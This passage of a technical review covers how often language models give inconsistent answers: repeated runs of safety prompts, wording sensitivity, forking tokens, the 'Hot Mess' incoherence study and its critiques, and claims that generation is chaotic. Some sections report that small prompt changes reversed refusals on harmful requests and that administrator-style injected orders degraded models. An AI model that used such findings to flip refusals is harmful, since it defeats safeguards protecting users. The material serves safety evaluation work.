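Larsen recommends far fewer runs because the aim is to learn what the model tends to do. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers in 92.5% of cases. The majority of three answers matched it in 95% of cases, and the majority of ten in 98%. Three runs are therefore usually enough for this aim. But if a harmful answer occurs in one run out of ten, three runs will miss it almost three-quarters of the time.

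The tester can stop as soon as two answers differ, so very unstable requests take few runs to identify. A request with even odds of either outcome takes three runs on average to show both. Stable requests account for most of the runs, because each needs all 29 before the tester can set it aside. Running all 876 of Larsen's requests 29 times would produce 25,404 answers per model, each of which a person or a program has to label.

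More runs also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it mislabels 1% of answers at random, a request that the model always answers the same way has a 25% chance of looking unstable after 29 runs. A tester can reduce this problem by labelling the minority answers a second time or reading them.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a short test with a long one on about 225 safety prompts, using GPT-4o and three open-weight models. The short test ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, and 82% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. The long test ran each prompt 20 to 100 times, with more runs at lower temperatures. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 runs, and models with similar scores on the short test differed by up to a factor of two on the long one.

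### Separating wording from chance

If a model refuses a request 70% of the time however the user words it, a tester who runs two wordings once each will see different outcomes with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, even though the wording has no effect. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) studied 25 language models working as judges of other text, on 880 items. Each model judged an item twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. To isolate the effect of rewording, they subtracted the model's agreement across the two wordings from its agreement with itself on the identical prompt.

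The table shows three of the models on the task of rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Agreement on the identical prompt | Agreement after rewording | Cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 67% | 33 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 74% | 18 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Llama gives the same rating every time until the instruction is reworded, while DeepSeek often changes its rating even when the request is identical. Without the repeated requests, the two models would look about equally sensitive to wording. DeepSeek's agreement falls only slightly further when the instruction is reworded, but this does not show that it is robust to rewording, because its agreement across identical requests is already low. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from cases in which agreement across identical requests is below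 90%.

In the remaining cases, rewording lowered scores by an average of 18 points for coherence, 6 for judging whether a statement is true, 5 for choosing the response that people preferred, and 3 for choosing the more relevant passage. After the team allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the first two drops clearly exceeded its threshold of 2 points. The comparison depends on the paired instructions meaning the same thing, for example "factually correct" meaning the same as "accurate", and nobody independently checked this for the released pairs.

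### Predicting which wordings will fail

In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) defined the task of predicting, from one wording of a question, whether a language model will answer it correctly. They built a dataset called PromptSET from 11,469 questions in two trivia collections, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, wrote nine rewordings of each question and then answered all ten versions. The team compared each answer with the known one.

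The predictors did poorly. On the TriviaQA questions, a text classifier trained on the dataset was right 66% of the time. When asked whether they could answer, the models were right only 47% to 52% of the time, largely because Llama answered yes to nearly every question. Judging from the published scores, the models answered a little under half of these prompts correctly, so always forecasting failure would have been right 52% to 55% of the time. On HotpotQA, the most accurate predictor, adapted from methods for forecasting how well a search query will work, was right 71% of the time. But the models answered only about 11% of those prompts correctly, so always forecasting failure would have been right about 89% of the time.

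A good score on this task would not show that a predictor can detect sensitivity to wording, because the label records only whether the model answered one wording correctly. A predictor that gave all ten versions of a question the same forecast could score well by recognising hard questions. Its forecasts would be useful to a developer, but they would not identify the questions whose outcome depends on wording.

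Some of the failures may also come from the rewordings or the scoring. When asked in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, Llama correctly answers Khartoum. When asked for a "geographical location" instead, it refers to the rivers' confluence in Sudan, which is scored as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that this kind of problem explains much of the sensitivity that researchers report. It tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Accuracy varied much less between templates when a language model judged the answers by meaning than when a program matched them against a fixed text. However, the JudgeSense results show that a judge's verdict can also change with the wording of its instructions.

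### Why wording matters

A rewording can affect the answer only through the numbers that the network computes from it. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, published in April, compare these internal states for pairs of prompts with the same meaning. Let Δh be the difference between the two states at some layer, and let *g* be the slope of the log probability of the correct next token with respect to the state. For small differences,

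|change in log probability| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖, approximately,

where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. If the slope has length 0.1 and the states are 2 apart, the log probability can change by at most about 0.2, which means that the probability rises by at most 22%.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The slope shrank, but the product of the two still rose. An image classifier that they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them, so there is little to make the outputs agree.

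The evidence for this account is mixed. Within each model family, models with a higher bound also scored higher on a standard measure of prompt sensitivity. Sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the two states to be equal at a chosen layer, but this is unsurprising because it removes much of the difference that later layers could act on. A high upper bound allows a large change in the output but does not cause one, and the approximation may fail for states as far apart as 70. The comparison with the image classifier is also unequal, because Liu and Chu scaled the image features to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart, but evidently did not scale the language model's states this way. Part of the growing distance between those states may just reflect their increasing length from layer to layer.

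In the same measurements, typing errors moved one 4-billion-parameter model's internal state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by synonyms. This suggests that typing errors are the riskiest of these edits. A typing error can break a familiar word into unusual tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the other tokens intact.

### Changing the input by degrees

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested in August how much change to its input a model can tolerate. Golsefid altered 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways, each at up to five levels of severity, which gave 4,473 tests. Six kinds of change kept the correct answer the same: paraphrase, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. The seventh made the problem impossible to answer, and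 the correct response was to say so. Golsefid recorded the lowest severity level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems.

None of the four models fell below the threshold under paraphrase or reformatting, and typing errors brought only the smallest, phi4-mini, below it. GPT-4o mini fell below it at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences and the third level of padding. Conflicting instructions, such as an added command to ignore the problem's rules, eventually brought every model below the threshold. The two strongest, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell below it only at the highest level, where the added text was presented as an order from an administrator.

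These results measure average accuracy, so they leave room for instability on single problems. If rewording makes a model fail five problems that it used to solve and solve five that it used to fail, its accuracy stays the same. (Rewording can also shift the probability of a harmful answer that is rare under every wording, which a test of this size would not reveal.)

Three of the four models recognised an impossible premise in only 7% to 8% of the problems that had one and mostly calculated an answer to the rest, so their failures were easy to predict. Phi4-mini, the weakest on the original problems, recognised 47% of the impossible ones, which makes its behaviour on them better but harder to predict.

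### Whether a tester could name unstable inputs beforehand

The subject of a request helps predict whether the answers to it will be unstable. Larsen sorted the harmful requests by keyword and found that about 100 of the 112 on copyright were unstable, with an average index of 0.57. None of the 15 on self-harm were unstable, and their average index was 0.99. Larsen suggests that training gives models clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing a protected text counts as harm. Another possibility is that a small model has only partly memorised the text, and the judge has to decide whether its attempt to reproduce it counts as compliance.

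The grouping is rough because Larsen chose the categories after collecting the answers, and 292 requests matched none of the keywords. Even where none of 15 requests was unstable, the true share could be as high as about 18%. Still, *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports a similar split in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, where small changes to the prompt reversed over 20% of refusals for some texts, such as ransomware notes, but none for executable malware.

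Surface features of the text are less useful for predicting instability. Larsen trained a classifier to identify unstable requests using eight such features, including word count, average word length and the number of alarming words such as "bomb". It reached an AUROC of 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5. Requests with alarming words tended to be more stable, and those with several sentences less so, but both correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.21). Larsen trained and tested the classifier on requests from the same two collections, so it could do worse on requests from real users.

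Jordan's work on Claude Opus 5 suggests that borderline requests are hard to describe in words. For a test set, Jordan needed questions that Opus 5 would refuse at least once in four tries. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote questions from a written description, 10% qualified. When it saw examples of questions that Opus 5 had refused and others that it had always answered, 70% qualified. When Opus 5 was asked to write questions that it would find hard, 22.5% qualified. The examples helped less once Jordan made the generator cover a wide range of subjects, and only 22.8% of those questions qualified. Opus 5 may always refuse some of the qualifying questions, so these figures measure success at finding refusals, not just instability.

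A list of risky features made for one model may not apply to another. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found that the effect of a given kind of paraphrase differs between models and between parts of a dataset, and that averaging over paraphrases hides these differences. Similarly, in Golsefid's tests, irrelevant sentences that badly hurt GPT-4o mini's performance made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

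## Single tokens that decide the outcome, and the effect of long reasoning

Repeated runs show how often a model gives each outcome, but not where in the answer the outcome is decided. The last few tokens mostly follow from the text before them, so the outcome usually looks certain by the end of an answer. A tester who measures the model's confidence from those tokens may see nearly 100%, even for an input that often gives a different answer when run again.

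A *forking token* is a token where another likely choice would sharply change the outcome distribution. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, found a clear case in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. A question from HotpotQA depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At the first token, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct, with an estimated confidence of about 40%. Robin Tunney remained the most likely answer until the 34th token, where the model named the actress as Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. From then on, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara as the answer. If that token had been "Robin" instead of "Mia", the final answers would have been completely different.

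### Forking Paths Analysis

To find such tokens, Bigelow and colleagues first have the model produce a single answer by greedy decoding, called the base path. At each position in it, they list up to ten tokens that the model gave a probability of at least 5%. For each listed token, they keep the text before that position, add the token, and sample 30 continuations from the model. A second language model then extracts the final answer from each continuation.

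The results give an outcome distribution for each position, which is the average of the distributions after each possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Suppose that the model can write token A with probability 0.7 or token B with probability 0.3, and that the final answer is "yes" in 90% of continuations after A and 10% after B. The chance of "yes" at that position is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

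If the base path takes A, the chance of "yes" jumps to about 0.90 at the next position. If A and B are synonyms, both sets of continuations have the same outcomes, so the chance does not jump.

The last step is a statistical test for abrupt changes. The team reduces the series of distributions to one curve, which shows how far the distribution at each position is from the one at the start. It then compares a description of that curve with no breaks to one made of separate straight segments, and reports an abrupt change if the data favour at least one break by more than nine to one.

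Analysing each answer took about a million tokens and cost about $2, so the team used only about 30 items from each of seven tasks. It found abrupt changes in 63% of the last-letter items and in none of the coin-flip items, which are simple yes-or-no puzzles. In a last-letter item, the model has to join the last letters of four names ("Forrest Juanito Allan Candice" gives "tone"), so a single wrong letter makes the answer wrong.

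Some forks occurred at tokens that carry little meaning. In one school mathematics problem, an opening parenthesis led mostly to the answer $3,528, while the word "by" in the same place led mostly to $504. The correct answer, 21, was the most probable at the start but disappeared partway through.

The analysis uses much more computation than is needed to learn that an input is unpredictable. Generating thirty complete answers of 200 tokens each takes 6,000 tokens and already gives an estimate of the outcome distribution at the start. The extra computation locates the fork, and a developer could use that location to decide where to check the model's reasoning.

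### The chance of staying on course

The test for abrupt changes follows the answer the model wrote. An unlikely token that would have led to a different outcome barely affects the average at its position, but these small risks add up over the many positions in a long answer. Bigelow and colleagues combine them using survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live.

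Let the *hazard* h(t) be the total probability of the tokens at position *t* that would divert the outcome, meaning that they would change the outcome distribution by more than a set amount. The chance that an answer of *T* tokens gets through without a diversion is

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

With a hazard of 0.5% at every position, an answer of 200 tokens has a 0.995^200, or 37%, chance of no diversion. (The paper prints the formula as one minus the product of the hazards, which would rise with length. The falling curves it reports fit the standard formula.)

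The results in the table use a strict threshold. With two possible outcomes, a token counts as a diversion only if it changes the probability of one of them by more than about 42 percentage points, for example from 50% to over 92%.

| Task | Items with an abrupt change | Average chance of no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0% | 20% |
| Last letters | 63% | 30% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% | 33% |
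| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27% | 18% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 32% | 26% |
| StoryCloze (writing a short story) | 7% | 27% |

The coin-flip items have no abrupt changes, yet their average chance of no diversion is only 20%. Both can be true if many positions each carry a small risk of diversion, because the outcome distribution then shifts gradually. A tester who looked only for abrupt changes would consider the outcomes of these items settled.

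These survival figures probably overstate how often the final answer changes. A token that lowers the chance of an outcome from 95% to 50% counts as a diversion, but half of the diverted answers still end in that outcome. The estimates are also noisy. The team weights each continuation by its probability, although random sampling already makes probable continuations more frequent. As a result, a few of the 30 continuations may dominate the estimate and make some harmless tokens look like forks.

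### Forks in newer models

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) checked how much of the apparent movement was noise. It analysed 100 multiple-choice questions on two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and a version of Llama trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It used 200 continuations per candidate token, and 1,000 for two of the questions. For an outcome with a true probability of 50%, the estimate has a typical error of 9 percentage points with 30 continuations and 1.6 points with 1,000. With 1,000 continuations, the curves became smooth almost everywhere, but sharp changes remained at a few positions. Most tokens therefore have little effect on the outcome, and the remaining forks are not sampling noise.

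Smooth curves take fewer samples to estimate because neighbouring positions carry nearly the same information. The team's software first looks for breaks in the curve, called forks, and then pools the samples between them. This reduces the sampling needed by a factor of about 15 between forks, or about 4 if the forks also have to be located accurately. Sampling only at every 16th token mostly misses the forks. For the largest forks, which shift at least 20% of the probability between answers, pooling was slightly worse than using the raw data.

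Reasoning models write much longer answers, so researchers often resample after each sentence instead of each token. *Thought Branches* (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on questions where a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, had changed the model's answer. The experimenters kept the first part of the model's reasoning, had the model continue from there 100 times, and recorded how the distribution of answers changed as they kept more sentences.

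Guessing the fork from a single answer takes much less compute. In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) had three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters write up to 2,048 tokens by greedy decoding, picked the position where the model was least confident, and sampled 32 continuations from there. A majority vote over these was usually about as accurate as a vote over 32 complete answers and took 3% to 30% fewer tokens. However, the method was meant to get better answers with little compute, and good accuracy does not show that the chosen positions were forks.

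Low confidence in a token is, on its own, a poor sign that the token will decide the outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is uncertain between "company" and "company's", where either choice leads to the same result. Its method therefore also samples continuations after each candidate token. A token that the model writes with fair confidence can still decide the answer. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three school mathematics problems in which a small Llama model's preference for common tokens led it to leave out part of the problem. In one, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then did not count the birthday host. When the experimenters weakened that preference, the next word became "invited", and the model counted the host and got the right answer.

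It is less clear how early in an answer the outcome becomes fixed. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) resampled one reasoning model's answers from the 25th and the 200th token. Accuracy dropped sharply in both cases, which the paper attributes to the model committing early to one line of reasoning. But if a model continues its own randomly drawn beginnings under unchanged settings, its average accuracy cannot change, because the new answers come from the same distribution as the old ones, so something else in the set-up must have contributed to the drop. Al-Khalili and colleagues, by contrast, found that branching later could improve the results substantially.

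### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Whether longer reasoning makes behaviour less predictable has to be measured. If the hazard stayed at 0.5% per token, the chance of no diversion would fall from 37% after 200 tokens to less than 1% after 1,000, and long reasoning would make almost every input unpredictable. But the hazard can fall to zero once the outcome is settled, and a model that corrects a mistake can return to its earlier course.

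The largest set of measurements comes from the "Hot Mess" study, which Hägele and colleagues published in January 2026. They use *error-incoherence* to mean the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and on software repairs.

The software repairs show how the split works. Suppose that the model's code passes a certain test in a share *y* of the runs, and that a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. Then

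error = 1 − y, bias² = (1 − y)², variance = y(1 − y).

If the code passes in 80% of runs, the error is 0.20, of which 0.04 is bias and 0.16 is variance, so error-incoherence is 80%. If it passes in 20% of runs, the error is 0.80, of which 0.64 is bias and 0.16 is variance, so error-incoherence is 20%. The code is equally inconsistent in both cases, but error-incoherence is four times higher in the first because it divides the variance by the total error.

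Error-incoherence rose with the average length of a model's reasoning on a question, and with the number of actions it took in software repairs. Long reasoning tends to go with hard questions, so the team also compared different runs of the same question, splitting them at the question's median reasoning length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

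Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how long a model may think, instead improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that length is partly a symptom. A run may grow long because the model goes back and forth between answers, and this may also be why its errors are scattered.

Model size predicted error-incoherence less well than reasoning length did. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 showed no rise even on the hardest questions.

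### Objections to the measure

The study drew most of its early criticism for presenting its results as evidence about how powerful AI systems will fail. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A nearly perfect model counts as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also objected that the paper emphasised the rise in incoherence with model size, when in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones.

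A co-author of the study agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. A longer reply under the post included an apology for the hastily written summary on the company's blog but defended the paper. It described the relation between model size and error-incoherence as complex, and the relation with task length as extremely robust. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relation with model size "inconsistent" and the result on long tasks their most robust finding.

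A re-analysis in October 2026 did more damage to the claim about size. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran the study's own code on invented results for a question with three options. A model that picks the right answer in 8 of 9 runs gets an error-incoherence of 1.000, the maximum. One that picks the same wrong answer in 8 of 9 runs and the right one in the other gets 0.125. On multiple-choice questions, they show, the score for a whole set is roughly

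runs that depart from the model's most common answer / runs that miss the correct answer.

For example, a weak model might answer ten questions ten times each. On four of them it always gives the same wrong answer, which makes 40 misses. On the other six it is usually right but slips 20 times in all. Slips are 20 of its 60 misses, so its score is 33%. A stronger model solves the four hard questions every time and slips only 10 times on the rest. All 10 of its misses are slips, so its score is 100%, three times the weak model's, even though it slips half as often.

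Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two runs of the same question disagree and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families. The science questions gave the same result. Larger models were therefore more consistent, and the apparent rise came largely from dividing by a shrinking total error.

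This re-analysis did not cover reasoning length, and the same flaw cannot easily explain the length result. Models were less accurate on the questions that took long reasoning. Lower accuracy by itself would tend to lower error-incoherence, yet error-incoherence rose. On the science questions, Hägele and colleagues also report that the variance itself grew with length, not just its share of the error. For the open-ended safety questions, they converted each answer to an embedding and measured how widely the embeddings scattered, which requires no correct answer and no division. The scatter also rose with reasoning length in most cases, although some of it may reflect differences in wording.

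The cause of the length effect is still unknown. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long one can support more. Answers from long runs would then vary because of the questions, whichever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests instead that models lose track of information from early in a long task. Repeating that information just before the decisive step should then correct the error, but the post proposes this test without running it.

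Graham and colleagues also suggest that some of the inconsistency other studies report in frontier models may come from unclear questions or from choices where the model has no preference. They wrote 175 short questions meant to avoid both problems and ran each one 20 times on 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 4.8 then grouped the answers into incompatible positions. The models gave on average the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave about 2.4, and described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. Most of the models that can reason at length had long reasoning switched off, so the test shows that they give consistent short answers to clear questions but does not show whether they stay consistent when they reason at length.

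### What expected length can tell a tester

Developers can use long reasoning as a warning of scattered errors even if they don't know why the two occur together. Before release, a tester can run every question once or twice, note how long the model reasons, and spend most of the remaining runs on the questions with the longest reasoning. Running each of 1,000 test questions 30 times would take 30,000 runs. Running each question twice and then giving 28 more runs to the fifth with the longest reasoning takes 7,600, but it misses unstable questions that need little reasoning.

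A small, cheap model could provide a first ranking of the questions in place of the model being tested. Hägele and colleagues found that questions that lead one model to reason at length tend to do the same with others, even models from different companies. Human judgements of difficulty are a poor substitute for reasoning length. On the science questions, average reasoning length was about the same across the three hardest categories. Counting how often a model writes "Wait", which often marks a change in its reasoning, did not help consistently either.

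This ranking works better for groups of questions than for single ones. The study's averages settled after about 30 runs per question, but its estimates for individual questions may not have. Reasoning length also does not show which outcomes will occur, so it cannot separate a question with two harmless answers from one with a rare dangerous answer. The frontier models in the study date from 2025, so a tester would have to measure the relation again for a current model.

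Once a model is in use, a system can compare the length of a run with the usual length for similar questions. The model has started to reason by then, but it may not have answered yet. If the run is unusually long, the system can sample several more answers and combine them. In a test with o4-mini, averaging a group of answers reduced the variance in proportion to the size of the group and left the bias unchanged. Resampling is harder for an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file, because it cannot go back and try again.

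## Whether text generation is chaotic

Changing a single token can substantially change the rest of an answer, much as a small disturbance can change the weather weeks later. Some researchers have concluded that language models are chaotic in the physicist's sense. If they are right, a model's long answers would be unpredictable even with very precise control of the model and its input, and a standard measure of chaos might show which inputs make answers hardest to predict.

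### What chaos means

A chaotic system meets three conditions. It follows a deterministic rule, so its present state fixes the next one. Its motion stays within bounds without settling into a repeating cycle. And two states that start almost the same move apart exponentially. If the difference at the start is d(0), then after *t* steps it is about

d(t) = d(0) × e^(λt),

for as long as it remains small. Here λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is positive in a chaotic system. The motion has to be bounded because a debt under compound interest also magnifies small differences exponentially, yet is easy to forecast.

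Suppose that the difference between two runs of a language model grows by 10% with each token, so that λ is ln 1.1, or 0.095. A difference of 10⁻⁷ then reaches 0.1 after

ln(10⁶) / ln(1.1) = 145 tokens.

Making the initial difference ten times smaller delays this by only ln(10) / ln(1.1), or 24 tokens. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that weather forecasts have a limited horizon for the same reason.

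### The argument that language models are chaotic

Under greedy decoding, the text so far determines the next token, so generation is deterministic, at least in exact arithmetic. The internal states stay bounded because normalisation layers rescale them. The dispute is about whether small differences grow exponentially.

In July, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) argued in detail in *Chaos in reason* that text generation is chaotic. Using a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, they added small random numbers to the prompt's embedding, generated answers from the altered versions with greedy decoding, and compared the model's internal states token by token.

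They computed the Jacobian of each component to see what magnifies a difference. The attention blocks and the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, could both stretch a difference in every layer. Normalisation counteracts this by removing the part of the difference that points along the state and dividing the rest by the state's size. Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, carry the remaining difference forward. Across the whole network, a small change grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off and then shrank in the last ones. A second model, with 3.8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

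These measurements show that the blocks can magnify some differences within one pass through the network, but chaos in text generation would require a difference to keep growing from one generated token to the next. Jaca and colleagues also found that the last layer's states return close to earlier ones for short stretches and seem to form a fractal, as in many chaotic systems. They treat the fractal's dimension only as a rough indicator because it depends on how they measure distance.

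In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025), Li, Leng and colleagues had already concluded that language models are chaotic. They introduced a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent", which tracks changes from one layer of a model to the next, and reported that small changes to the starting values substantially affect the model's reasoning. In a 40-layer Qwen model, the size of the internal state grew by about 32% per layer over the first ten layers and by 8% per layer after that.

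But growth in the size of one state is different from separation between two states. If two states both double in length, the angle between them stays the same, and normalisation removes the extra length before the next block uses them. The quasi-Lyapunov exponent also measures growth across layers, like the exponents that Storm and colleagues computed for image classifiers, so it does not measure what happens over a long answer.

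### What discrete tokens change

In about 90% of the pairs of runs that Jaca and colleagues compared, both runs chose the same tokens at first, and the difference between their internal states stayed hidden or even shrank, which gives a negative exponent. Then one token differed and the runs separated rapidly. Because the difference jumped instead of growing smoothly over the generated text, exponential curves fitted it poorly. The team concluded that the discreteness of tokens "prevents a robust global estimate" of the largest exponent. In November, Farid still described the exponent over generated tokens as unmeasured.

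Jaca and colleagues instead count the tokens before two outputs first differ. Any comparison after that point is between texts that already differ. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) uses the same measure to compare greedy answers from three types of graphics processor.

Another of the July experiments suggests that the hidden difference does not sustain itself. The team limited the model's attention to a window of previous tokens. With a very short window, the runs diverged almost immediately. With a medium window, the altered prompt eventually left the window, identical tokens filled it, and the runs never diverged. With a window long enough to keep the prompt, the runs diverged consistently but later.

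Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the growing difference forward. But if generation were chaotic, the difference should persist in the later states even after the model can no longer attend to the prompt. The medium-window result fits a simpler explanation, in which the model keeps attending to the altered prompt and the same small difference could change a token at each step.

Farid names other weak points in the analogy. A network has between 6 and about 100 layers, too few for a long-run average across depth. Generation can take many more steps, but its state is the whole text so far, which grows with every token, so it never returns to an earlier state. At temperatures above zero, two runs that start identically can also diverge by chance. Greedy decoding can also fail by repeating one phrase until it reaches the length limit, instead of diverging.

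Text generation can become chaotic when researchers remove the discrete tokens. Farid describes work by Jones on a version that never picks a token, but instead feeds back the average embedding of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Depending on the temperature, this version moved between repeating cycles and chaos with positive exponents. The feedback loop can therefore be chaotic, but ordinary generation also chooses a token at each step, which erases any difference too small to change the choice.

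A closer match is stable chaos, in which a system evolves unpredictably even though all its Lyapunov exponents are negative (Ginelli, Livi and Politi, *Emergence of chaotic behaviour in linearly stable systems*). Infinitesimal differences die out in these systems, but differences above a certain size can spread. According to the review *Stable chaos* (2009), every known example contains an abrupt or nearly abrupt jump in its rule. Text generation has such a jump where the model chooses a token. This is only an analogy, because the theory concerns large arrays of coupled elements and nobody has shown that it applies to language models.

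### Rounding errors as a natural experiment

Rounding slightly disturbs every run, so researchers can test for chaos without altering the prompt. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show that the order of addition can change the result, using the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding each small number to 1 in turn gives 1, because each addition rounds back down.

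The order of the sums depends on the type and number of processors as well as the batch size (the number of requests that the server processes together). The problem occurs on ordinary processors as well as graphics processors, and Thinking Machines attributes it to changing batch sizes on both, in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The number format determines how large the errors are. BF16 keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, another 16-bit format called FP16 keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23.

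A rounding error can change which token ranks first, as it did in the answers about Richard Feynman. This happens either because the error has grown over many tokens or because the top two tokens were almost tied to begin with. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| | If differences grow by 10% per token | If differences stay level and flip near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Internal difference after 50 identical tokens | 117 times larger | About the same |
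| Effect of making rounding errors ten times smaller | Answers diverge about 24 tokens later | Flips become about ten times rarer |
| Where answers diverge | After the difference has had time to grow | Wherever two tokens nearly tie, even at the start |

(The "ten times rarer" assumes that very small gaps between the top two tokens are about equally common at every size.)

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, tested directly whether differences between runs grow. They ran requests in batches on five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and compared the stored internal values with those from a reference run free of batch effects. The difference showed no measurable trend before the first changed token. At that token it jumped to between 12 and 82 times its earlier level, because the two runs were then processing different tokens.

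Yuan and colleagues found that more precise arithmetic made a model's answers diverge much less often. They ran a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on the MATH500 benchmark under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With greedy decoding, its answers diverged across these combinations on over 90% of the problems in BF16 but on only 2.2% in the more precise FP32.

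FP32's rounding steps are 65,536 times finer. If differences grew by 10% per token, the finer rounding would delay divergence by only 116 tokens, and at 1% per token by about 1,100. The answers ran to thousands of tokens, so most should still have diverged at either rate. Under the near-tie explanation, almost none should diverge in FP32, which is much closer to the result, although 2.2% is more than expected.

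The points where answers start to diverge also fit near-ties between candidate tokens better than they fit chaos. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (September 2026), Du, Khan and colleagues ran the same models on the same processor in BF16 and FP16. Between 49% and 100% of greedy answers differed, depending on the model and the task. Outside the Qwen family, the median first difference came between the 34th and the 50th token.

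For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems diverged. Four diverged at the first token, before any difference could have grown over the generated text, and 11 diverged only after the 100th. The internal error was about the same size whether or not the answer diverged.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) nevertheless call part of this behaviour chaotic in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*. They changed prompt embeddings by amounts as small as rounding errors and followed the effect through two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Changes below a threshold that depends on the input vanished and left the output exactly the same. Above that threshold, rounding errors dominated and the output changed in sudden jumps. When the changes were larger still, their effect outweighed the rounding errors.

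Most steps in the tests had no effect. Dividing a rare jump by the tiny step that caused it gives a very large slope, even if the jump is small. In one test, a single measurement gave a sensitivity above 900, but the average of 100 slightly varied runs was near 600, close to the 615 that the Jacobian implies. The extra sensitivity therefore came from rounding noise added to an ordinary slope.

The jumps mattered most when the top two tokens were nearly tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted the embedding of "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were almost equally likely, then tested a grid of tiny changes around that point. The preferred token switched so often that the grid split into more than 800 separate regions. No one could predict the token there without reproducing the arithmetic exactly, but a tester could see from the scores that the two tokens were close.

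### Whether a narrow gap shows where answers diverge

Measuring the gap between the two highest token scores requires no extra model computation, since the model produces the scores anyway. In Du and colleagues' TinyLlama test, the top two scores were exactly equal at the point of divergence in 30 of the 59 diverging answers. Exact ties are common in BF16 because it can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125, so different scores often round to the same value. The other 29 gaps were above the team's threshold of 0.001, but the average over all 59 was only 0.04, so most of these were probably small too. At a comparable step in the answers that agreed, the average gap was 5.7.

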